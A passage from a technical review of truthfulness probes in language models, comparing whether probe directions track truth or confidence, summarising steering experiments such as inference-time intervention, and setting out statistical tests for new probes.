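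The directions for stated confidence and option probability were less separate. Kumaran computed each direction as a difference of averages and found a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 between them in Gemma 4, and about 0.80 in Gemma 3. In Gemma 4, he then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. Steering along either remainder still changed how often the model withheld its answer, so each kind of confidence can influence that decision on its own.

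*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, presented at ICML 2026, emphasizes the overlap more. It identified directions for uncertainty in the model's scores for multiple-choice answers. These directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence, and to whether the model delegated a question. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had a weaker and more selective effect, so the model can probably also use other information to decide.

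This doesn't contradict Miao and Ungar, who compared stated confidence with the model's success rate rather than with its output uncertainty. If a model's output confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, its stated confidence can share a direction with output confidence and be nearly orthogonal to the direction for accuracy. Training may also explain part of the difference, because Miao and Ungar's detailed geometry is for a base model, whereas the 70B model was instruction-tuned. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence agreed better with its answer uncertainty after instruction tuning, and better still after further fine-tuning.

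A change in how often a model delegates doesn't show that the model can predict which questions it will get wrong. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted sentences expressing confidence or doubt into models' reasoning. Doubt led to more delegation, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points, but the changes occurred on the right problems only slightly more often than chance.

### A probe that follows the answer the model keeps

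A conversation can separate truth from confidence, because a model may become more committed to an answer without the answer becoming more accurate. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was right, then kept the probe unchanged while a user repeated the question, agreed with the model or proposed a different answer.

If the probe tracked truth, its score for a wrong answer would stay about the same when the model repeated that answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the score of answers that remained wrong after a second request rose by 0.38 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. It fell when the user persuaded the model to abandon a right answer. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps.

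Part of the rise came from testing the probe on its own training questions. The probe separated right from wrong first answers perfectly on those questions, so the wrong answers must have started with low scores and had much more room to rise than to fall. On questions outside the training data, the rise was 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. Four other models showed no reliable rise, so the finding may not hold across models.

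Even for Qwen2.5-7B, token probability doesn't fully explain the result. The answer's probability also tended to rise when the model repeated it, as the confidence interpretation predicts. But among answers that stayed wrong, changes in probability were only weakly related to changes in the probe's score. Another possible explanation is that the later hidden states differ from the first-turn states in ways the probe wasn't trained on.

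After a user argued for a wrong answer, the probe fitted to the model's first replies also became worse at detecting right answers, although the model could still recognise them. The probe's AUROC on new questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while P(True) stayed at about 0.86.

### Orthogonal directions that affect the same behaviour

Reasoning models often propose an answer, go back to check it, and then propose it again. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) used this behavior to compare confidence with commitment. The three models tested, each with 32 billion parameters, proposed an answer about eight times per response, although 87% of responses contained only one distinct answer.

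The model rated its confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposal. The difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings gave a confidence direction. Comparing final proposals with earlier ones gave a commitment direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122 in the layers compared.

They then steered the models forward and backward along each direction. The table shows the difference between the two results. Backtracking is the probability that the next token is a word such as "Wait" or "But".

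| Model | Backtracking, commitment direction | Backtracking, confidence direction | Rating, commitment direction | Rating, confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 6.1 |

The confidence and commitment directions are nearly orthogonal, but they changed backtracking by about the same amount. The commitment direction had much less effect on the confidence ratings.

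Later layers could produce this pattern. Let *c* and *b* be orthogonal vectors of length 1 for confidence and commitment, and suppose a later layer measures confidence and adds a multiple of it to commitment:

$$h' = h + k\,(c\cdot h)\,b$$

Adding α*c* to the hidden state *h* then adds α*c* + *k*α*b* to *h*′, so steering confidence also changes commitment. Because *c* · *b* = 0, adding α*b* to *h* adds only α*b* to *h*′, so steering commitment doesn't change confidence. Cheng and colleagues didn't look for such a component, but they found that the confidence direction's effect on backtracking peaked in earlier layers than the commitment direction's.

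Raising confidence didn't make the models more accurate. When Cheng and colleagues steered from an early proposal onward, responses became about 1,300 tokens shorter with little change in accuracy. Steering from the start shortened responses by 8–20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. This direction therefore appears to affect when a model stops checking, not whether it finds the right answer.

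Even if steering along a direction changes a model's behavior, the model may not normally use that direction in the same way. In the DeepSeek model, steering along the confidence direction strongly changed backtracking, but a hidden state's position along that direction didn't correlate with whether the model went on to commit to its answer. Removing the direction would test more directly whether the model needs it. But if a model has several directions for the same property, as Ying and colleagues found for truth, removing one may change little even if the model normally uses it.

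## What happens when a model is steered along the direction?

Steering a model toward higher confidence shortened its responses without making them more accurate. Developers usually hope that pushing hidden states toward the "true" end of a truthfulness direction will replace wrong answers with right ones. Whether this works depends partly on what the direction tracks, but some limits apply to any fixed vector.

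### What a fixed vector can change

Steering adds a vector *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden state *h*. If a probe computes the score *w* · *h* + *b*, the score after steering is

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+\alpha\, w\cdot v$$

Steering changes the probe's score by α *w* · *v* for every question and every answer. If *v* is the probe's own direction, the score always rises, so a higher score after steering is no evidence that the answer has improved. The probe's AUROC at that layer doesn't change, because every score moves by the same amount.

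The effect on the model's output is just as simple if the steering happens at the last layer. Ignoring normalisation for now, the model gives token *t* the score *u*ₜ · *h*, where *u*ₜ is that token's row in the output matrix. For a right token *r* and a wrong token *s*, steering changes the gap *g* between their scores to

$$g'=g+\alpha\,(u_r-u_s)\cdot v$$

The added term doesn't contain *h*, so it gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty, regardless of the question. Suppose it raises the score of "Paris" by 1 relative to "Lyon". This helps if the question asks for the capital of France, but does equal harm if it asks which French city hosts Interpol's headquarters. If each token in a pair is the correct answer equally often across a set of questions, the average change in the gap between the correct and incorrect answers' scores is zero.

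Fixed bonuses can help when right answers share the same words. For example, adding a bonus to NO has the same effect as moving the cut-off between YES and NO, which made Villuri and colleagues' small model more accurate. Phrases used to decline a question also start with the same few tokens, whatever the question is. In the made-up example below, a vector adds 1.5 to the score of "I have no comment" and leaves the other scores unchanged.

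| Case | Right answer | Wrong answer | "No comment", before | "No comment", after | Reply before | Reply after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | Right | Right |
| Hesitant and right | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.5 | Right | No comment |
| Hesitant and wrong | 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | Wrong | No comment |
| Confident and wrong | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | Wrong | Wrong |

If "no comment" counts as truthful, truthfulness rises from 50% to 75%. But right answers fall from two to one, and the confident error remains.

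Adding a fixed vector can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Normalisation can cause this by shrinking all the scores together, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' small model. If the vector is at right angles to the differences between the candidate tokens, it affects the gaps between their scores only by changing the hidden state's length. Normalisation divides by that length, so doubling it reduces a gap of 2 to 1. With two candidates, the probability of the more likely token falls from 0.88 to 0.73, which still leaves it as the model's answer.

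### How steering at an earlier layer could help

The layers after an earlier intervention aren't linear, so the same vector can have different effects on different questions. For a small α, the change in the gap is approximately

$$g(h+\alpha v)-g(h)\approx\alpha\,\nabla g(h)\cdot v$$

where the gradient ∇*g*(*h*) records how the gap responds to each number in the hidden state. The gradient varies with the question, so one vector could favour "Paris" in one case and "Lyon" in another. The facts must still come from the model's parameters or the prompt.

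One way this could work is by strengthening recall. Suppose a later layer uses the hidden state's component along a direction *c*, of length 1, to decide how strongly to add *m*(*h*), the associations it has retrieved about the subject:

$$h'=h+(c\cdot h)\,m(h)$$

If adding α*c* to *h* doesn't affect *m*, it adds α*c* + α*m*(*h*) to *h*′. The second term depends on the question: it favours the right answer if the retrieved associations do, and has no effect if the model has stored nothing relevant. But if the model's strongest association with Obama is "Chicago", adding α*c* makes that wrong birthplace more likely.

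Steering could also lower the score of a popular false answer. Suppose the right answer has a score of 2.5 and a misconception has a score of 3, of which 2 comes from a mechanism that repeats familiar phrases. If steering halves that contribution, the misconception's score falls to 2, below the right answer's. This works only if the right answer already has a fairly high score, and it could make the model less accurate on ordinary questions, where the familiar phrase is usually correct.

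### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to make models more truthful by steering, which was tested on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Each attention step consists of several heads, which separately bring in information from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each head's output at the end of a question and answer to tell true answers from false ones, and the best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then took the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model wrote its answer, shifted each head's output in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones.

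A fixed matrix converts each head's output into an addition to the hidden state, so the shifts at one layer combine into a single constant vector. Li and colleagues point out that a developer could write this vector permanently into the model. Because they steered at many layers, later layers could turn these constant vectors into effects that depend on the question.

The table shows percentages before and after steering for LLaMA-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 classified each answer as true or not and as informative or not. The main score was the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, so the "informative" column is calculated by dividing the main score by the share of true answers.

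| Model | True | Informative | Product | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 97 → 94 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

"I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The models were prompted to give this reply unless they were completely certain. LLaMA-7B gave it more often as the steering strength increased.

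Declining to answer explains only part of the gains in truthfulness. For Vicuna, the share of uninformative answers rose by about 9 percentage points, while the share of true answers rose by 33. For Alpaca, informativeness hardly changed. But some of the new true answers are just more cautious. Asked who is unambiguously the greatest basketball player of all time, the model named Michael Jordan before steering and said there was no single answer afterwards. A vector that makes cautious wording more likely could produce this change without helping the model recall any more facts.

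Other changes are harder to explain this way. When asked which cities get more snow than Montreal, the model originally answered that Montreal gets more than any other Canadian city. After steering, it named Buffalo, Syracuse and Burlington. Steering also made some cautious answers worse. The model had correctly answered that there is no country where everyone loves anime, but after steering it named Japan.

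Abstention can't raise the multiple-choice score, which depends only on which of the supplied answers has the highest probability. Steering raised that score by only 3 to 6 points. The same directions also improved LLaMA-7B on three other sets of questions, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are also small, but they can't come from "no comment" replies either. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also reports that steering Gemma-3 along a truthful direction of this kind improved its factual accuracy, though it did little to stop users from talking the model out of its answers.

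How much steering helped depended heavily on the direction used. With LLaMA-7B, the product score was 42.3% for the difference of means, 34.8% for the probe's weights and 31.2% for random directions, compared with 30.5% without steering. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. Steering did worse than putting worked examples in the prompt, with 43.5% against 49.5% when both methods could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions.

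### More truthful, less informative

Steering reduced informativeness more in a later model. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, applied inference-time intervention to LLaMA2-7B-chat. The share of true answers rose from 66.8% to 94.5%, but the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 80.6%. If every newly uninformative answer replaced a false one, these answers would account for 19 of the 28 points gained in truthfulness.

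Cheng and colleagues' own method uses probes to monitor the answer as the model writes it. When the probes indicate a problem, the method goes back ten tokens and rewrites them with steering. With this method, 93.9% of answers were true and 85.8% were informative. As the researchers increased the steering strength or the number of heads, truthfulness kept rising and informativeness kept falling. They attribute both trends to greater truthfulness inside the model. However, the drop in informativeness fits a growing tendency to decline or hedge better than it fits stronger recall of the right facts, which would not by itself make answers less informative.

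Other experiments show that a fixed vector can change a model's willingness to answer:

- *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) added a direction associated with unfamiliar entities. The number of questions on which the model abstained rose from 132 to 316 out of 400.
- *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) steered a model to reduce social bias. The model switched to the "unknown" option on 23.1% of questions where the context left the answer open, but also on 20.8% of those where the context settled it. For questions about religion, accuracy on the settled ones fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.
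- *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested how Qwen3-4B responds when a user challenges its answer. Steering cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy didn't change.

None of these vectors was fitted to separate true answers from false ones, so they show only what this kind of intervention can do. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) provides evidence more relevant to truth probes, using 4,000 PopQA questions and three models. Steering along a difference of means turned far more hesitant errors than confident ones into abstentions, as in the made-up example. Steering along a random direction produced the same pattern much more weakly. When steering changed the answer instead, the paper's interpretation is that it slightly shifted the balance between nearly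 tied answers rather than retrieving the fact.

### Errors on known and unknown facts

If steering works by strengthening recall or weakening a competing answer, it should mainly correct errors on facts the model has stored. *HACK* (Simhi et al.) tested this using its own four-category classification of errors.

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | Hesitation | Certainty misalignment |
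| The model doesn't know the fact | Informed hedging | Uninformed guess |

The researchers measured knowledge by collecting six answers to each question, as in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was. For the three models, about two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about one-third of the Natural Questions answers counted as known. The researchers left out questions with only some right answers, which made up fewer than 6% of the total.

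The models again made errors on known facts when the prompt changed. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original test, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Across prompts, the models got between 4% and 14% of the known facts wrong.

The researchers computed a steering vector for each kind of error by subtracting the average state for errors from the average state for right answers. They added each vector at 48 attention heads. The table gives the results for their most realistic prompts. The last two columns combine the steering results with each model's error rate to estimate the effect of steering the model on 1,000 questions whose answers it knows.

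| Model and questions | Unknown facts, errors repaired | Known facts, errors repaired | Repairs per 1,000 known facts | Right answers lost per 1,000 known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 4.7% | 21.2% | 8 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 15.8% | 8 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6.3% | 18.5% | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 3.9% | 13.4% | 9 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 5.4% | 19.0% | 20 | 60 |
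| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 5.3% | 23.2% | 21 | 37 |

Steering repaired more errors on known facts than on unknown ones for every model, dataset and prompt type. Across all prompts, the repair rate on TriviaQA was 13–21% for known facts and 5–7% for unknown ones. This is good evidence that steering depends on what the model has stored. The few repairs on "unknown" facts are consistent with this, because six answers can miss a fact the model has stored. If the right answer has a probability of 5%, five samples will all miss it 77% of the time.

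The difference could arise even if the vector doesn't strengthen recall. When a model knows a fact but answers wrongly, the right answer probably scores only slightly lower than the wrong one, so almost any disturbance might reverse their order. Comparing how many wrong answers the vector corrects with how many random vectors of the same length correct would show how much the direction itself contributes.

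Even on known facts, steering left about four in five errors uncorrected. Applying it to every known question would also do more harm than good, because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. With Llama on TriviaQA, steering corrects 15.8% of errors and spoils 3.0% of right answers, so it improves accuracy only on questions where the chance of an error is above about 16%, while the average chance is 5%.

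A probe could in principle select those questions. *Room to Reconsider* tried this with its own steering direction, using probes that predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether the first answer was right. Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B.

Stronger steering doesn't remove the trade-off. In a small preliminary test with Llama, Simhi and colleagues doubled the steering strength at the attention heads. The share of known-fact errors repaired rose from 13% to 29%, but the share of correct answers that survived fell from 98% to 90%. Steering the whole hidden state at five layers, instead of selected heads, left no correct answers.

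The steering results don't distinguish hesitant errors from confident ones, but Simhi and colleagues tested other remedies on the confident errors, including methods that make the model abstain when its certainty is low. These certainty-based methods worked well on errors in general but poorly on confident ones. The gap was much smaller for probe-based abstention.

The errors in this study came from deliberately varied prompts, so they may differ from those in ordinary use. The grading also required an exact match, so it could reject correct answers that were worded differently. The researchers manually checked 40 supposed errors and found one such case.

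### Two null results from 2026

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that steering didn't turn a wrong answer into a right one in any of their tests. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means direction and added it to the hidden state at the last prompt token, at one layer. They tried six strengths on each model, three positive and three negative, for a total of 42 combinations.

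The test was narrow because it changed only one token position at one layer, whereas inference-time intervention acts on dozens of heads at every token the model generates. Half of the 42 settings also steered away from the "true" end of the direction. The probes were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five models with at least 410 million parameters, output confidence detected errors better than the probe did.

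A correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. Each model made at least 180 errors, and even random changes to that many wrong answers should correct a few. Roy and colleagues report that the rate stayed at zero when they sampled the answers, although sampling a second answer without steering normally corrects some errors. The steering or the grading may therefore not have worked as intended, so this result is weak evidence about steering in general.

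A larger experiment on medical exam questions is more convincing. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in at least six of ten sampled attempts. Liu classed the long wrong attempts at these questions as "overthinking". Because the model can reach the right answer, these errors should be good candidates for correction by steering.

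A probe distinguished correct attempts from overthinking ones with 81.5% accuracy, but none of 29 steering configurations reliably improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Liu varied the type of direction, strength, number of layers and token position, and tried up to five directions at once. For one of the main configurations, the estimated change was −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4), so a small gain is still possible.

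This time the steering clearly changed the output. In the three conditions Liu examined in detail, 38–56% of the answers changed, and a single option letter accounted for 33–52% of all answers after steering. A fixed vector would have this effect if it mainly made one letter more likely regardless of the question. As a check on the code, Liu also steered the model along a direction for refusing requests, and its behaviour changed as expected.

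Liu's explanation is that the error direction overlaps with the computation the model needs to solve the problem. About 88% of the overthinking direction was shared with the directions for other kinds of error, and adding this shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The model's answers therefore depend on the direction, but steering along it doesn't make them more accurate.

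A small neural network that computed a different change for each hidden state did better, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong. This fits the view that correcting errors requires an intervention that depends on the question, although the gain is modest.

Liu's results may not apply to factual recall, because medical exam questions require several steps of reasoning, during which an error can develop. The main experiments also used one 8-billion-parameter model, though nine configurations with Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

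A direction can work perfectly for detection and still be useless for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe separated invented entities from real ones with an AUROC of 1.0, but steering along its direction made fabrication worse. The paper traces this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the output. A refusal direction did steer the model, though it detected invented entities only weakly. The result concerns whether an entity exists, not whether an answer about it is true.

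### What each reading implies

The five readings lead to different expectations about steering and suggest different uses for the probe.

| If the direction tracks | Pushing toward "true" would probably | More promising uses |
|---|---|---|
| Truth or stored knowledge | Repair some errors on stored facts, if later layers use the direction to choose an answer | Choosing among candidate answers |
| Recall | Strengthen whatever the model associates with the subject, right or wrong | Looking up documents when little is recalled |
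| Confidence | Make the model commit more firmly to the answer it already prefers | Abstaining, looking up documents or sampling again |
| Question difficulty | Leave the difficulty of the question unchanged | Sending hard questions to a stronger model or a person |

The results so far fit the confidence row best, though not perfectly. Steering has mostly changed how firmly models commit to an answer, how often they decline, and how much confidence they state. Gains in accuracy have been small, as in Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA test. But small gains don't prove that a direction tracks confidence, because the hidden states could contain stored knowledge along a direction that later layers don't use.

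A confidence signal can improve a system without correcting any answers. Liu used a probe to decide when the medical model should abstain. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610, but letting the model answer only the 60% of questions with the highest scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. The model's stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but asking for it changed the answers.

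Taking the most common of ten answers also raised accuracy by 7.4 points over the whole test, but it required ten times as much sampling. On Liu's training questions, this corrected every overthinking error, but only because an error is defined as overthinking when most attempts at the question are right. It corrected only 18.6% of the other errors. Voting works when wrong answers are scattered, but if a model gives the same wrong answer seven times out of ten, that answer usually wins the vote.

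Retrieval can help even when the model hasn't stored the relevant fact, because the documents supply it. Roy and colleagues point out that a question-only probe is convenient for this, since it can trigger a search before the model writes its first token. But if the probe tracks only confidence, a confident error won't trigger a search, an abstention or another sample.

A method can correct a model's answer without outside information only if the model has stored the fact or can work it out, and if the method uses information about the particular question. Choosing among sampled answers meets the second condition because the probe scores each answer separately. Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy this way. In Liu's experiment, sampling ten answers per medical question and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised accuracy by 5.3 points, although none of the 29 steering configurations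 had reliably raised it.

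## How should a new truthfulness probe be tested?

To test which of the five readings fits a new probe, a researcher needs the model's own answers to several thousand factual questions, each graded right, wrong or withheld, and at least 16 more sampled answers per question. The researcher should train the probe on some of the questions and run every test on the others.

### Comparing answers of equal confidence

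The first step is to measure confidence in two ways, neither of which uses the hidden states. One is the typical probability of the answer's tokens, which *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* computes as

$$c=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, *c* is 0.84. The other measure is the share of sampled answers that agree in meaning with the model's default answer. Token probability can be low just because the model hesitates between two wordings, while agreement depends on the luck of a few samples. A result that holds for both measures is more convincing.

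The researcher then sorts the test answers into bands of similar confidence and computes the probe's AUROC within each band. If band *b* has *R* right and *W* wrong answers, the average over bands is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_b R_b W_b\,\text{AUROC}_b}{\sum_b R_b W_b}$$

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) use this kind of average to measure how much image data reveal about a sensitive attribute beyond what a permitted label already reveals. They warn that the average can hide a single band in which the score does well, so researchers should report each band too.

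In the earlier example of 100 answers, 54 of the 60 confident answers and 10 of the 40 unsure ones were right. Only 624 of the 2,304 right-wrong pairs have both answers in the same confidence band, so the ordinary AUROC depends mostly on how the probe ranks confident answers against unsure ones. A probe that scores 0.60 among the confident answers and 0.70 among the unsure ones averages 0.65 within bands.

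A score above 0.5 is evidence against the view that the probe tracks confidence. Differences in question difficulty could still produce such a score, unless the researcher compares right and wrong sampled answers to the same question that have equal confidence.

### Noise in measured confidence

The main pitfall is that answers with the same measured confidence can have quite different true confidence. Suppose a model always gives its favoured answer to each of 500 questions, and 95% of those answers are right. On each of another 500 questions, it gives its favoured answer 80% of the time, and 60% of those favoured answers are right. The researcher counts a favoured answer as confident if all eight samples agree with it. All 500 answers in the first group then count as confident, but so do about 17% of those in the second, since 0.8⁸ is 0.168.

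| How often the model gives the answer | Answers in the "confident" band | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| 80% | 84 | 50 | 34 |

The model was unsure about more than half of the wrong answers in the band. A probe that perfectly measured true confidence and nothing else would score the first group above the second. Its AUROC within the band would be 0.74, so it would seem to detect something beyond confidence. With 20 samples per question, only 1.2% of the unsure answers would fall in the band, and the same probe's AUROC would be about 0.54.

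Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show the same problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33. Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely, because a larger sample makes the leftover correlation statistically significant. In one scenario with 3,000 observations and a noisy control variable, a redundant predictor seemed to add information 48% of the time, when the error rate should have been 5%.

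Researchers can detect this problem by setting aside some samples and using their agreement in place of a probe score. This score contains only confidence, so if it does clearly better than 0.5 within the bands, the bands are too noisy for the test. In the example, eight extra samples would score about 0.70. Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend including the noise in the statistical analysis and checking whether the conclusion holds across a range of assumed noise levels.

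### How many wrong answers the test needs

Confident errors are rare, which limits how precisely a researcher can measure AUROC among confident answers. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give an approximate standard error for an AUROC of θ, based on *W* wrong and *R* right answers:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(W-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(R-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{WR}}$$

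$$Q_1=\frac{\theta}{2-\theta},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

For an AUROC of 0.65, this gives the following results.

| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0.044 | 0.56–0.74 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.042 | 0.57–0.73 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.61–0.69 |

A test with 50 wrong and 500 right answers can show that a probe does better than guessing, but it can't distinguish an AUROC of 0.60 from one of 0.70. Collecting ten times as many right answers barely helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are confident and 5% of those are wrong, finding 200 confident errors takes about 8,000 questions. Multiple answers sampled from the same question aren't independent, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole questions.

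### Adding the probe's score to a regression on confidence

Bands discard information about small differences in confidence. A regression can use it. The researcher first predicts whether each answer is right from confidence alone, then adds the probe's score *s*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=f(c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\frac{p}{1-p}=f(c)+\gamma s$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the answer is right, and *f* should be a flexible function of both confidence measures. If *f* were linear and the true relationship were curved, the probe could seem to add information only because it captured the curvature. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler regression of this kind, with two confidence measures and two probe scores as predictors.

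To test whether γ differs from zero, the researcher doubles the increase in log-likelihood from the first regression to the second. If the probe adds nothing, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, advise against testing whether AUROC increases. In their simulations with 500 cases, the likelihood test detected a weak but real predictor about 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the usual test of the AUROC difference. The increase in AUROC on new questions still helps describe how much the probe adds.

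Noise in *c* can produce a significant γ, just as it can produce a high AUROC within bands. A γ near zero is evidence only about this probe. The hidden states may contain further information that the probe did not learn to use because confidence already predicted most of the training labels. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a way to check for such information. They train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, then subtract the first probe's performance from the second's. If confidence is the baseline, the second probe needs to find only the information that confidence lacks.

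### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also do well by memorising which topics or names go with which label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this for probes that identify a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

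| Probe | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words, so its result is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

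A researcher can check whether a truthfulness probe could rely on topic by giving each topic a random label, such as "right" for every answer about record labels and "wrong" for every answer about authors. If the probe, trained on these labels, predicts them well for new questions from the same topics, it can identify topics, and its score on the real task may partly reflect which topics the model is good at.

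*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses another control, which shuffles the real labels within groups. The groups are positions in a chain of reasoning, but confidence bands would work the same way. A control probe trained on labels shuffled within each band can learn that confident answers are usually right, but nothing else about correctness. If the real probe ranks the test answers no better than this control, the comparison gives no evidence that the real probe uses anything beyond confidence.

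### Erasing confidence from the hidden states

A further test is to remove confidence from the hidden states and train a new truth probe on what remains. Deleting the direction that a confidence probe found isn't enough, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a hidden state (*y*, *y*), which stores the same value twice. A probe might read only the first copy, and deleting that copy leaves the second intact. In Jiang's experiments on small models, a new probe recovered the original accuracy after this kind of deletion in every case checked.

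*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that removes all linear information about a label. It relies on a theorem: no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average hidden state. The method rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that varies with the label, and undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that achieve this, it changes the hidden states least, as measured by average squared distance. For a single number such as confidence, the formula reduces to

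$$h'=h-\frac{\hat c(h)-\bar c}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat c)}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,c)$$

where ĉ(*h*) is the confidence that a linear regression predicts from the hidden state and c̄ is the average confidence. For continuous values like this one, the guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error. A nonlinear probe may still recover confidence.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, so the researcher should train a new confidence probe and test it on other questions. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives an example of a good result. A probe explained 90% of the variance in the erased property before erasure and none afterwards. An eraser fitted to shuffled values left the 90% unchanged, so deleting an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the loss. With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, fitting the eraser takes many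 thousands of answers, but these don't need to be graded.

A drop in the truth probe's AUROC after confidence is erased is hard to interpret, because erasure also distorts the truth signal. Confident answers are right more often, so a probe that tracks truth must give them higher scores on average, but erasure forces the average scores for confident and unsure answers to be equal. He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear scores whenever confidence and truth are associated.

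Their formula shows how large the distortion can be. In the example of 100 answers, suppose a truth probe scores a right answer above a wrong one in 80% of pairs, whatever the confidence of the two answers. If its scores follow bell curves of equal spread and erasure only shifts them, its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The AUROC within each band stays at 0.80, so the researcher should repeat the within-band test after erasure.

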